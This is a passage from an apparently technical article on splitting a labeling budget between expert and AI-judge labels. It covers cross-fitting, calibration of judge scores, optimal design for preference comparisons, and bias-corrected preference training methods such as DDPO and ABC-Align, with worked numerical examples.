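A similar split worked best in an experiment with survey data. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) divided 1,000 human responses about diet between fine-tuning a language model and correcting its predictions. The estimate was most accurate when 20% of the responses went to fine-tuning, and they recommend keeping 60% to 80% for the correction.

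The predictions saved few human responses, however. In a separate test with 100 human responses to each of three questions, models fine-tuned on earlier waves of the same survey raised the effective sample size by less than 2% on average. Giving the model a description of each person's past behavior, without fine-tuning, raised it by 7%. Yet before correction, the estimates based on these descriptions were off by 51% on average, compared with 35% for the fine-tuned models. A method with a larger average error can still be more useful once the correction removes that error.

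### Cross-fitting

A fixed split uses each label only once. *Cross-fitting*, an idea that statisticians have used since at least the 1990s, lets every label serve both purposes without testing a judge on its own training data. With 240 physician labels, it works like this:

1. The company divides the labeled answers at random into ten groups of 24.
2. It fine-tunes ten copies of the judge, each on nine of the groups, or 216 answers.
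3. Each copy rates the 24 answers it hasn't seen. The company averages the gap between physicians and judges over all 240 answers.
4. All ten copies rate the unlabeled answers, and the company adds the measured gap to their average.

The estimate is unbiased because each copy's labels have the same expected value on the answers held back from it as on the unlabeled ones. In the medical example, the standard error would be about 1.40 points for the fast learner, compared with 1.86 for the best fixed split. The slow learner would now be worth training too, with a standard error of 1.80 points instead of 2.00.

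These figures assume that the ten copies make nearly the same predictions. Chen and colleagues show that the usual variance formula still holds for large samples in that case. Copies trained on only 216 answers may differ more, which would reduce the gain.

Zrnic and Candès found that cross-fitting gave narrower intervals than a single split when estimating rainforest loss, incomes in California and the share of spiral galaxies. On the income data, the single split did worse than using the labels alone, while cross-fitting did better than both. They didn't optimize the single splits, which used a fixed 10% or 20% of the labels for training. In simulations where the available information was unrelated to the outcome, using the labels alone was best.

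Wang and colleagues assumed that each label could either improve the judge or correct it, but not both, and they didn't test cross-fitting. By their scaling law, ten-fold cross-fitting would lower the variance by roughly 30% compared with their best split.

Cross-fitting takes ten rounds of fine-tuning and ten judge labels for every unlabeled answer. To save money, the company could have each copy of the judge rate a different tenth of those answers. Cross-fitting also requires a training process that can start from scratch each time, so it doesn't work when an engineer improves the judge's prompt by hand, because the engineer can't forget the answers that should have been held back.

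### Calibrating the judge's scores

*Calibration* is a cheaper way to improve a judge. It leaves the judge itself alone and uses expert labels to learn how its scores translate into the experts' scale. The simplest version fits a straight line, as in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026):

expected expert score = α + β × judge's score

Here α is an offset for a judge that is too harsh or too lenient, and β is the change in the expert score for each extra point from the judge. (This α is unrelated to the one in the scaling law.) A company that uses power tuning gains nothing from such a line, because the correction already removes the offset and the best λ equals β.

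*Isotonic regression* is more flexible because it requires only that a higher judge score never translates into a lower expert score. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the usual method, which merges neighboring scores that are out of order and gives each merged group its average expert label. Suppose physicians accept 50% of the answers that the judge scores at 6, 80% of those at 7 and 70% of those at 8, and each score has the same number of answers. The calibrated values are 50%, 75% and 75%.

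*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) points out that if the company fits this curve and measures the remaining gap on the same answers, the gap is exactly zero. Reusing the answers is often harmless for calibration, unlike for fine-tuning. Tenenbein's 1970 estimate does the same, and its two acceptance rates are too few to overfit 200 verdicts. But a curve with many steps can fit chance variation in a small sample, so *Right Order, Wrong Scale* uses five-fold cross-fitting.

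With 240 labels, the medical company should probably start with calibration. In the earlier example, asking the judge for a probability and calibrating it in three groups raised ρ² from 0.57 to 0.65. With unlimited judge labels, this increase would lower the standard error from 1.94 points to about 1.75, a bigger improvement than the fast learner gained from the best fixed split.

Calibration can't add information that the judge's scores lack. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* compared AI judges' scores with workers' ratings. Calibration removed the average error, but even the best judge's calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so using them could reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 8.5%.

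A calibration that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular model. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 scores from an expert panel to calibrate a jury of AI judges that had been stricter than the panel. After calibration, the difference between the best and worst evaluated models shrank from 29% to 13%. The method forces the average gap between jury and panel to be zero across the whole sample, so the zero gap doesn't show that the jury scores each model fairly.

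*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends testing the calibration with a few new expert labels for every model. If a model's calibrated scores are too high or too low on average, the paper advises recalibrating or not reporting a score for that model. In its experiment, a calibration fitted to one model's answers passed this test for three other versions but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one.

Choosing among judges also uses expert labels. If the company tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with physicians, the winner's agreement will partly reflect luck. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore divides the human labels into one set for proposing combinations of judges, one for calibrating them and one for picking the winner. Comparing more candidates requires more labels in the last set. The company would then need more labels to correct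 the winner's average. With 240 labels in total, it should compare only a few prompts.

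## How should the budget be split when the labels train a model?

Suppose the company now wants to improve its model instead of measuring it. It shows a physician or the AI judge two replies to the same question, asks which is better, and trains the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones. The correction that removed the judge's bias from an average doesn't apply directly to training, so the choice of labels matters more.

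When labels train a model, the value of each label depends on what the model has already learned. For example, the tenth comparison decided by a missing dosage warning may change the model a lot, while the thousandth in which a thorough reply beats a brief one changes it very little.

### Three regimes

Mallen and Belrose found that cheap labels suit small budgets and accurate labels suit large ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a language model from 2024, on questions with two possible answers. Accurate labels came from the datasets' answer keys, and weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model one sixteenth the size. Mallen and Belrose assigned made-up prices of $1 to each accurate label and $0.10 to each weak one. Llama trained first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of accurate ones. Each stage ended when accuracy on held-out labels stopped improving, and those labels counted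 toward the budget.

These are the best mixes they found, averaged over three datasets on which guessing would give 50%:

| Budget | Weak labels, as a share of all labels | Weak labels, as a share of spending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | about half | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | about 4% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose call the three regimes "quantity-dominant", "mixed" and "quality-dominant". $65 buys either 65 accurate labels or 650 weak ones, and Llama could still learn more from weak labels after those 650. With $257, roughly 1,200 weak labels bring Llama close to the most it can learn from them, and about 135 accurate labels then improve it further. With $4,097, accurate labels alone are enough.

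The boundaries between the regimes are approximate. When Mallen and Belrose averaged over five datasets instead of three, buying only accurate labels was already best at $1,024. The difference from the table is smaller than it seems, because the table's mix at that budget spends only about $40 on weak labels. Changing the price of weak labels didn't change the pattern much. Weak labels from a larger Qwen model were more accurate and worked better alone, which made the mixed regime less pronounced.

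Larger models needed fewer labels. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 1,024 accurate labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels helped it. Today's stronger models may also need only a few accurate labels for tasks like these.

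That might not hold for the medical company. Mallen and Belrose chose tasks for which the model already had most of the relevant knowledge and training only had to draw it out. A model without knowledge of which drug combinations are dangerous would need many more labels. The tasks also had only two possible answers, whereas the company's model has to write a full reply.

### What one comparison adds

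So far, all labels of one kind have counted equally. *Optimal experimental design*, a branch of statistics, deals with which measurements to take when each one costs money. For preference labels, it usually starts from the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952. Each reply has a score r, and the chance that a labeler prefers reply A to reply B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reward model learns scores that make the observed preferences likely. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored response has a 73% chance if it leads by one point and a 98% chance if it leads by four.

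Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a reply's features, such as its thoroughness and its dosage warnings. (In practice, the features are often hundreds of numbers from the last layer of a neural network.) If z is the list of differences between the two replies' features, a comparison adds

p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

to the *information matrix*. The inverse of this matrix gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

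*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) points out that a useful comparison needs two properties. The replies must differ in their features, which makes z large, and the winner must be uncertain, which makes p(1 − p) large. We learn little from a comparison whose result we could have predicted. p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both replies are equally likely to win, but only 0.018 when one wins about 98% of the time. The two properties often conflict, because replies with very different features also tend to have very different scores.

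A *D-optimal* design is the set of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix. This minimizes the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

The simplest case has two features, with separate information about each. Say the company has 100 units of information about how much physicians value thoroughness and 4 units about how much they value dosage warnings. The standard errors of the two weights are 1/√100 = 0.1 and 1/√4 = 0.5, and the determinant is 100 × 4 = 400. One more unit about thoroughness would raise the determinant to 404, while one more about warnings would raise it to 500. The next 96 units should therefore all be about warnings, which gives the company 100 of each.

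Random selection would do this only if the pool happened to contain the right comparisons. If 25 of every 26 units in the pool concern thoroughness, buying 26 units gives these results:

| How the company chooses | Thoroughness | Warnings | Determinant | Standard error for warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 125 | 5 | 625 | 0.45 |
| D-optimal for the new batch alone | 113 | 17 | 1,921 | 0.24 |
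| D-optimal, counting earlier labels | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.18 |

The second row splits the new batch evenly because it ignores the labels the company already has. Shen and colleagues tested both D-optimal versions and call the last one "past-aware". If the pool already covered both features evenly, choosing at random would do almost as well as either version.

### Random errors and systematic ones

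The same theory shows how much a cheap label is worth. Suppose the judge's preferences match the physicians' except that a share e of its labels flip at random. If physicians prefer the first reply with probability p, the judge picks it with probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

A change in p now moves the judge's labels only (1 − 2e) times as much. Information is proportional to the square of this response, divided by the variance of the label. In a close comparison, the variance is about 1/4 with or without flips, so a label keeps about (1 − 2e)² of its information:

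| Random flips | Information kept | Information per dollar, judge at 1/10 of the expert price | Judge at 1/100 of the expert price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6.4 times the expert's | 64 times |
| 20% | 36% | 3.6 times | 36 times |
| 30% | 16% | 1.6 times | 16 times |
| 40% | 4% | 0.4 times | 4 times |

At the medical company's prices, the judge would be the better purchase as long as it flipped fewer than 45% of its labels. Flipped labels lose more information when physicians agree more about which reply is better. If physicians prefer one reply 90% of the time, labels from a judge that flips 10% of them keep 39% of the information instead of 64%, but they still provide far more information per dollar than a physician's labels.

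If the errors are purely random, then, the company should spend its whole training budget on the judge, whereas for measurement it was best to spend about 90% on physicians. The splits differ because random flips mostly shrink the estimated score differences toward zero without changing which reply scores higher.

Systematic errors do change it. Suppose physicians' labels imply a weight of +0.5 on dosage warnings, but the judge's labels imply −0.2 because the judge favors confident replies that leave warnings out. If the company pools 4 units of information from physicians with 100 from the judge, the combined weight is

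(4 × 0.5 + 100 × (−0.2)) / 104 ≈ −0.17

The model would learn to omit warnings. The calculated standard error would be only about 0.1, because the information matrix treats biased labels as unbiased. A D-optimal rule would then direct new comparisons to other features, making the mistake even harder to notice.

This may help explain why Mallen and Belrose found that accurate labels worked better at large budgets. If the weak labels had contained only random errors, at a rate below about 34%, they would have been the better choice at every budget, according to the formula. But a small model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and the larger model can learn that mistake. This is only a partial explanation, because the questions in their study had definite answers, and random errors on such questions do more harm than the formula suggests.

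### Choosing comparisons in advance

A D-optimal design needs the probabilities p, which nobody knows before the labels arrive. One solution is to leave out the factor p(1 − p) and choose comparisons by their features alone. The company can then send all the comparisons to physicians in a single batch.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to questions with two or more answers. They proved that an optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, where d is the number of features. In one test, they took 2,000 questions from a human preference dataset published by the AI company Anthropic and described the answers with 36 features, so the design needed at most 666 of the questions. It ranked the answers as accurately with 300 labels as random selection did with 1,000. On another dataset, with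 five answers per question, the design did as well with 150 labels as the best competing method did with 500.

These savings are probably close to a best case. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the human feedback with an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, so it matched the method's assumptions exactly. They also measured how well the fitted model ranked answers, not whether a language model improved.

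In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) studied what such a design can guarantee. They measured error as the gap in true score between the best reply and the reply the reward model would pick, for the prompt where that gap is largest. With T labels, their design keeps this error to roughly d/√T, and they proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many labels.

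The result is of little use for ordinary budgets because the constants are very large. Scores in this setting can differ by at most 2, but with 36 features, the error is guaranteed to be below 2 only after more than four million comparisons. The paper's main text includes no experiments showing how the design performs with fewer.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a design without p(1 − p) is not guaranteed to be optimal, since it can select pairs whose features differ greatly but whose winner is obvious. Its method keeps the factor, using estimates of the unknown weights.

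### Dividing comparisons between people and AI

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also selects who labels each comparison, by choosing the most informative combinations of comparison and labeler. A company with both physicians and an AI judge could account for price by ranking these combinations by information per dollar, but this would work only if the judge's errors were mostly random.

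If the errors are systematic, the company needs to know where they occur. Suppose it has 1,000 comparisons, and the judge picks the wrong reply in 40% of the 150 that concern dosage and 5% of the others. The judge labels all 1,000 for $200 and makes about 102 mistakes. The company then spends $3,000 on 150 physician labels. If it chooses the comparisons for physicians at random, about 87 mistakes remain. If it sends them all 150 dosage comparisons, about 42 remain, all on other topics.

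In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI model first labels every pair, and developers train a reward model on the result. People then relabel selected pairs, the developers retrain the reward model, and the process repeats. The reward model can help locate errors because it learns which features usually decide the winner. If the AI preferred the more accurate reply in all but one comparison, the reward model would give the label on that comparison a low probability, and a person could check it.

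This kind of check works best for isolated mistakes. If the AI always prefers confident replies without dosage warnings, the reward model learns that preference too, and its scores match the wrong labels. Some of the pairs sent to physicians should therefore come from a random sample, or from topics where a mistake would be dangerous.

Mallen and Belrose tried a simple form of routing. They trained a model on weak labels first, then bought accurate labels for the questions on which it was least certain. At a budget of $257, this gave 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for random selection. That gap is about as large as the variation between runs, and the two methods tied at the other budgets tested.

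Adding two example questions with weak labels to the prompt produced a larger gain, with no need to buy better labels. It raised accuracy at a budget of $65 from 70% to 75%, which was most of the improvement that came from quadrupling the budget.

### What the comparisons should help predict

D-optimality reduces uncertainty about all the weights, but the company may care about some of them more than others. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that what matters is which reply wins each comparison. Suppose the estimated score difference is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.4 for another. Standard designs favor the first pair because its interval is wider, even though the whole interval lies above zero and the winner is already clear. The second pair's interval includes zero, so its winner is still uncertain.

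Their simplest method subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and queries the pair with the highest result. The first pair gets 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 and the second gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. In an artificial case with 100 unrelated pairs, where the true difference is 1 for 99 pairs and 0.1 for the other, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to about 200 with this method and about 10,000 with a standard design. Zhao and Jun also report better results than existing methods on real preference data.

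The objection to this approach is that mistakes about near-ties are often harmless, because the company loses little by training on the wrong winner when two replies are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun answer that a reward model should order all replies correctly, not just find the best one. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much a more accurate reward model improves the final language model.

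Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address that question directly. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They proved that the gap between the trained model and the best achievable one is governed by a single quantity, which weights the uncertainty in each direction by its effect on the model's behavior. For two separate features, it is

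w₁/m₁ + w₂/m₂

where m is the information about a feature and w is the harm that an error in its weight does to the final model. The best amounts of information are proportional to √w, much as in Neyman allocation. If errors about thoroughness did four times as much harm as errors about dosage warnings, the company would need only half as much information about warnings. It would stop collecting it at 50 units instead of 100.

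The true values of w depend on the finished model, so Han and colleagues calculate them from the model before training. This is reasonable as long as training doesn't change the model too much, and they prove a limit on the loss from the substitution.

### Does selection beat random sampling?

Results on language models are mixed. Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs of replies to label, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and replies from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, and retrained the reward model. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by the two D-optimal rules ranked new replies best and gave the most stable results. These two rules did better with smaller batches, because each retraining improved the next choice. All the rules became more efficient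 when pairs could combine replies to different prompts. However, the labels came from an existing reward model, and the experiments did not use the trained reward models to train a language model.

In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a language model from 2019, to write positive film reviews using 175 comparisons. They chose the comparisons either by picking 175 prompts from 1,000 or by picking one pair from eight replies to each of 175 prompts. Both methods balanced positive sentiment against closeness to the original model better than an arbitrary choice did.

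In another experiment, they used their design to choose 50% or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs, then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on them. GPT-4.1 preferred this model's replies to the dataset's own more often than it did for a model trained on arbitrarily chosen pairs. In simulations, their design also beat random selection, while favoring the replies that the original model was most likely to write worked poorly. Developers who compare only a model's most typical replies may therefore get poor results.

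Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, came to the opposite conclusion about a different method, *online* DPO, in which the model writes new replies throughout training and a judge labels some of them. Their active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in score. They tested it with models of up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, and measured how often the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version.

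Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, model and judge. It won all six combinations that used a judge from the GPT-5 family:

| Task and model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 86% | 79% |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85% | 66% |
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 69% | 65% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 55% | 49% |
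| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58% | 52% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53% | 49% |

Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's own replies are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. The one possible benefit they saw in active selection was that it sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. In two harmlessness settings, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points on standard benchmarks with random selection, while its scores stayed almost unchanged with active selection. But in one of the general-instruction settings, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points with active selection and none with random selection. Each average comes from only three runs, so a single failed run could account for either result.

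The experiment is weak evidence against D-optimal selection, because the active method prioritized pairs with a large predicted difference in score. In the Bradley–Terry model, the winners of these pairs are the easiest to guess. A comparison with a four-point difference provides 7% as much information as an evenly matched one with the same features. The results do show that an intuitively appealing selection rule can perform worse than no rule.

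Active selection also took 181 seconds per training cycle, while random selection took 9. That is a serious drawback when an AI judge supplies the labels almost for free, but not when 64 physician labels cost $1,280. The company could have physicians label one batch of random pairs and an equally large batch chosen by a D-optimal rule, train a model on each, and compare the two models' replies to new questions. If physicians can't tell the difference, random selection is the simpler choice.

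## Should bias be removed when training on cheap labels?

The correction from the sections on measurement also works for training, if the company applies it to the *loss*. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's prediction fits a label, and training changes the model to lower the average loss. Because this is an average, the difference estimator applies to it:

corrected loss = (average loss on the judge's labels, over all N comparisons) + (average of expert loss − judge loss, over the n comparisons with both labels)

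If physicians label a random sample, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss the company would get if physicians labeled everything. This holds for every version of the model, however biased the judge is.

In the last section's example, pooling the labels gave dosage warnings a weight of −0.17, although the physicians' labels implied +0.5. The corrected loss would give a weight close to +0.5 on average. But the correction relies on the 4 units of information that physicians supplied, so unless the judge's labels track theirs closely, the estimate would be less precise than the pooled one, with a standard error of around 0.5.

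### Correcting each step

A model learns in many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and computes the *gradient*, which shows how to change the model's internal numbers to lower the loss fastest. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, correct this gradient directly. Their method, PP-SSL, uses

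gradient = g_H + λ × (g_all − g_G)

where g_H comes from the expert labels, g_G from the proxy labels on the same items, and g_all from the proxy labels on a much larger batch. The difference in parentheses averages to zero, so the gradient is unbiased for any λ.

The best λ depends on how much the judge's errors vary, which nobody knows in advance and can change as the model learns. PP-SSL therefore adjusts λ after every step. Every λ gives the same gradient on average, so the λ with the shortest gradients also has the lowest variance. Shoham and colleagues report that when the proxy labels were poor for one subgroup of the data, adjusting λ worked better than either pooling the labels or fixing λ beforehand.

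### Debiased preference training

DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a reward model, gives each reply the score

r = β × log(probability of the reply under the new model / probability under the original model)

and puts the scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the preferred reply. If reply A leads reply B by one point, and so has a 73% chance of winning, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler preferred A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B.

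*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) puts this loss into the corrected formula and calls the result Debiased DPO, or DDPO. When the physician and the judge agree on a comparison, the correction for it is zero. When the physician prefers A and the judge prefers B, the correction is 0.31 − 1.31 = −1.

DDPO also handles human labels on replies from a different source. Suppose physicians compared replies from last year's model, and the judge has labeled replies from this year's. The judge may make different mistakes on the two sets, so DDPO gives each physician comparison the weight

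w = (P_new(A) / P_old(A)) × (P_new(B) / P_old(B))

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities that each model would write the reply. If this year's model is twice as likely to write A and three times as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times.

These weights can become extreme for long replies. If the new model gives each of 300 word fragments a 1% higher probability, the ratio for that reply is about 20. The theory behind DDPO assumes that the weights stay within limits. A company can avoid the problem by having physicians label a random sample of the new replies.

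The theory also shows that a more accurate judge reduces the number of expert labels needed. The error from having few expert labels is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the disagreement rate and n is the number of expert labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this error as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

A companion method, DIPO, avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, which can cause DPO to overfit when one reply almost always wins. DIPO maximizes the probability that people would prefer the new model's reply to the original model's. During training, the new model keeps writing replies, and the judge estimates how often they win. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labeled comparisons, weighted to match the replies that the two models write now. Errors in the judge's preferences and errors in the weights affect the result partly through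 their product, so DIPO tolerates moderate errors in both. But generating replies throughout training takes a lot of compute.

### How well did the correction work?

Xia and colleagues started with datasets in which every comparison had a trusted label. To simulate an AI judge, they flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels for a fifth of the comparisons. In one further test, a small model served as the judge and a larger model stood in for the human; the two agreed on 62% of comparisons. The table shows how often the trained models' outputs won against the starting model's (for film reviews) or against reference replies:

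| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| Summaries | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Dialogue | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Dialogue, with a weaker AI as judge | 72% | 79% | 84% |

DDPO clearly beat pooling the labels, but the results don't show that the cheap labels helped, because no model in the comparison was trained on the human labels alone. By the rule in the last section, a label with a 40% chance of a random flip keeps about 4% of its information, so 80 such labels are worth about 3 true ones, and the 20 true labels used with them supplied nearly all the information.

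Part of DDPO's advantage may also have come from restoring the size of the score differences, which random flips shrink. A smaller β could have done the same, but the experiments used the default settings throughout.

The evidence for DIPO is weaker. On summaries, it won 72% of comparisons, while the same method without the correction won 66%. But a simpler uncorrected version that didn't generate new replies won 73%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's win rate to 78%, compared with 85% from true labels alone.

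Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, used the same kind of corrected loss for models that generate images, and did include human labels alone as a baseline. They had human preferences for 1,250 pairs of images and used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images, to label another 3,750. They scored the trained models with PickScore, an automatic predictor of human preference:

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
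|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, pooled | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

With the correction, the AI labels were about as useful as human labels for the same pairs. On a second dataset, though, the four scores for each image model were within 0.08 points of each other, and for Stable Diffusion 1.5, pooling did slightly better than the correction.

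A test with more AI labels shows the effect of bias more clearly. Pham and colleagues held the number of human labels at about 1,200 and increased the number of AI labels from 3,000 to 98,000. With pooling, the score peaked at 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,000. With the correction, it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96.

One result suggests that the correction does more than remove bias. When CLIP, an older model, supplied the AI labels, it agreed with people only about half the time, no better than guessing. The corrected method still scored 21.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 21.76 for human labels alone. Guesses contain no information about human preferences, so the gain must have another source or be due to chance.

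A possible source is the size of the corrections. Pham and colleagues show that their loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. An item without an expert label keeps its proxy label, and an item with both gets the label

G + (total items / expert-labeled items) × (H − G)

If experts label a quarter of the items, a pair that the judge marked 0 and the expert marked 1 gets a label of 4, and a pair with the opposite marks gets −3. Normally, a label of 1 stops affecting the model once the model gives that outcome a probability near 100%. With a label of 4, the push toward that outcome is 4 minus the probability, so it never falls below 3. These items may therefore affect the model more than they would with human labels alone.

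The altered labels also explain why the correction is noisy. The correction comes entirely from a few disagreements, and each one counts several times. If physicians labeled only 1% of the comparisons, each disagreement would get a label of 100 or −99.

### The case for leaving some bias

The first section showed that a company with fewer than 59 physician labels gets a more accurate average from the biased judge alone. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about gradients. An unbiased gradient keeps some variance however many proxy labels a developer adds, because the expert labels are few. Accepting a little bias can remove much more variance.

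Their gradient has two adjustable weights, a and b:

gradient = a × g_H + b × g_all + (1 − a − b) × g_G

The weight a controls how much of the judge's bias the method removes, and b controls how much it uses the large batch of proxy labels. With a = 1, the gradient is unbiased and b corresponds to λ in PP-SSL. With a = 0 and b = 1, the method trains on proxy labels alone.

Let B be the size of the average gap between the proxy and expert gradients. The combined gradient has a bias of (1 − a)B, whatever the value of b. The company can therefore choose b just to minimize the variance. With unlimited proxy labels, this leaves a variance of a² × S/n, where n is the number of expert labels in the batch and S is the variance in the expert gradient that the proxy gradient can't predict. (S corresponds to Var(H) × (1 − ρ²) in the measurement problem.) The total squared error is

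error = (1 − a)² × B² + a² × S/n

A small increase in a lowers the first term at a rate of 2(1 − a)B² and raises the second at a rate of 2a × S/n. The error is lowest where these rates are equal:

a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

Putting a* back into the formula gives an error of a* × S/n. Full correction gives S/n, the lowest variance any unbiased gradient of this form can have. For S = 1 and n = 100, the floor is 0.01:

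| Squared bias of the judge (B²) | Best a | Error, proxy labels only | Error, full correction | Error, best a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

With a good judge, the best mixture has a fifth of the error of full correction, but using the proxy labels alone does almost as well. With a bad judge, the best mixture is close to full correction and improves on it by only 10%. Partial correction helps most when the judge's squared bias is about as large as the variance from having few expert labels.

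Dorner and colleagues' limit on how many expert labels a judge can save applies only to unbiased estimates. A method that accepts bias can save more, but it no longer guarantees that the judge's mistakes will cancel out.

The developer doesn't know B or S, so ABC-Align adjusts both weights during training. It can't just look for the shortest gradients, as PP-SSL does, because a biased gradient might be short only because it points the wrong way. ABC-Align splits each batch of expert labels in half, uses the two halves to estimate how much of the change in length comes from bias, and subtracts that part.

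### Tests of partial correction

Frankel and colleagues first trained reward models on about 78,000 human comparisons. They kept the human labels for 1% to 10% of the comparisons and simulated a judge for the rest by flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the true labels at random. In the hardest case, with 1% human labels and 20% flips, ABC-Align predicted 77% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone. ABC-Align was the best method in all nine combinations of human-label share and flip rate.

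They also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by DPO, again with random flips (10%). The table shows how often the trained model gave the higher score to the preferred reply:

| Share of true labels | True labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 68% | 71% | not given |
| 30% | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

In a third experiment, the model learned to solve school math problems through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It attempted each problem eight times, and training favored the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. An automatic check of the final answer served as the expert label for 5% to 30% of the problems, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of new problems with 5% expert labels and 75.2% with 30%, which was 1.5 to 2 percentage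 points higher than with PP-SSL.

Random flips rarely change which reply a model learns to prefer, so tests that use them make bias look less harmful than it often is. Frankel and colleagues therefore also tried real reward models as judges, whose disagreements with people were concentrated on matters of style such as length and formatting. With human labels for 5% of the comparisons, the accuracies were:

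| Judge | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

This is the best evidence for partial correction, but the last row is puzzling. The untrained scorer's labels agree with people no more often than chance. With the best weights, ABC-Align should ignore those labels and match the 66% accuracy from human labels alone. Instead it gained 5 points, much as the image model gained from CLIP's guesses. Some of ABC-Align's advantage in the other rows may have the same unexplained source.

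Another part of the advantage comes from tuning. In a separate test with 5% human labels and 10% flips, the automatic versions reached about 68% accuracy with partial correction and 64% with full correction. The best fixed weights gave about 69% and 67%, roughly halving the gap. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, where ABC-Align reached 77% with fewer human labels and more flips.

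### One step or many

The formula for a* minimizes the error of a single step, but training takes thousands of steps. Random errors in different steps partly cancel out, while a constant bias pushes the model in the same direction at every step.

Take the good judge from the earlier table, with B² = 0.0025. Training on its labels alone adds a bias of 0.05 at each step, and full correction adds a random error of about 0.1. If nothing pulled the model back, the accumulated errors would be:

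| Steps | Proxy labels only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 |

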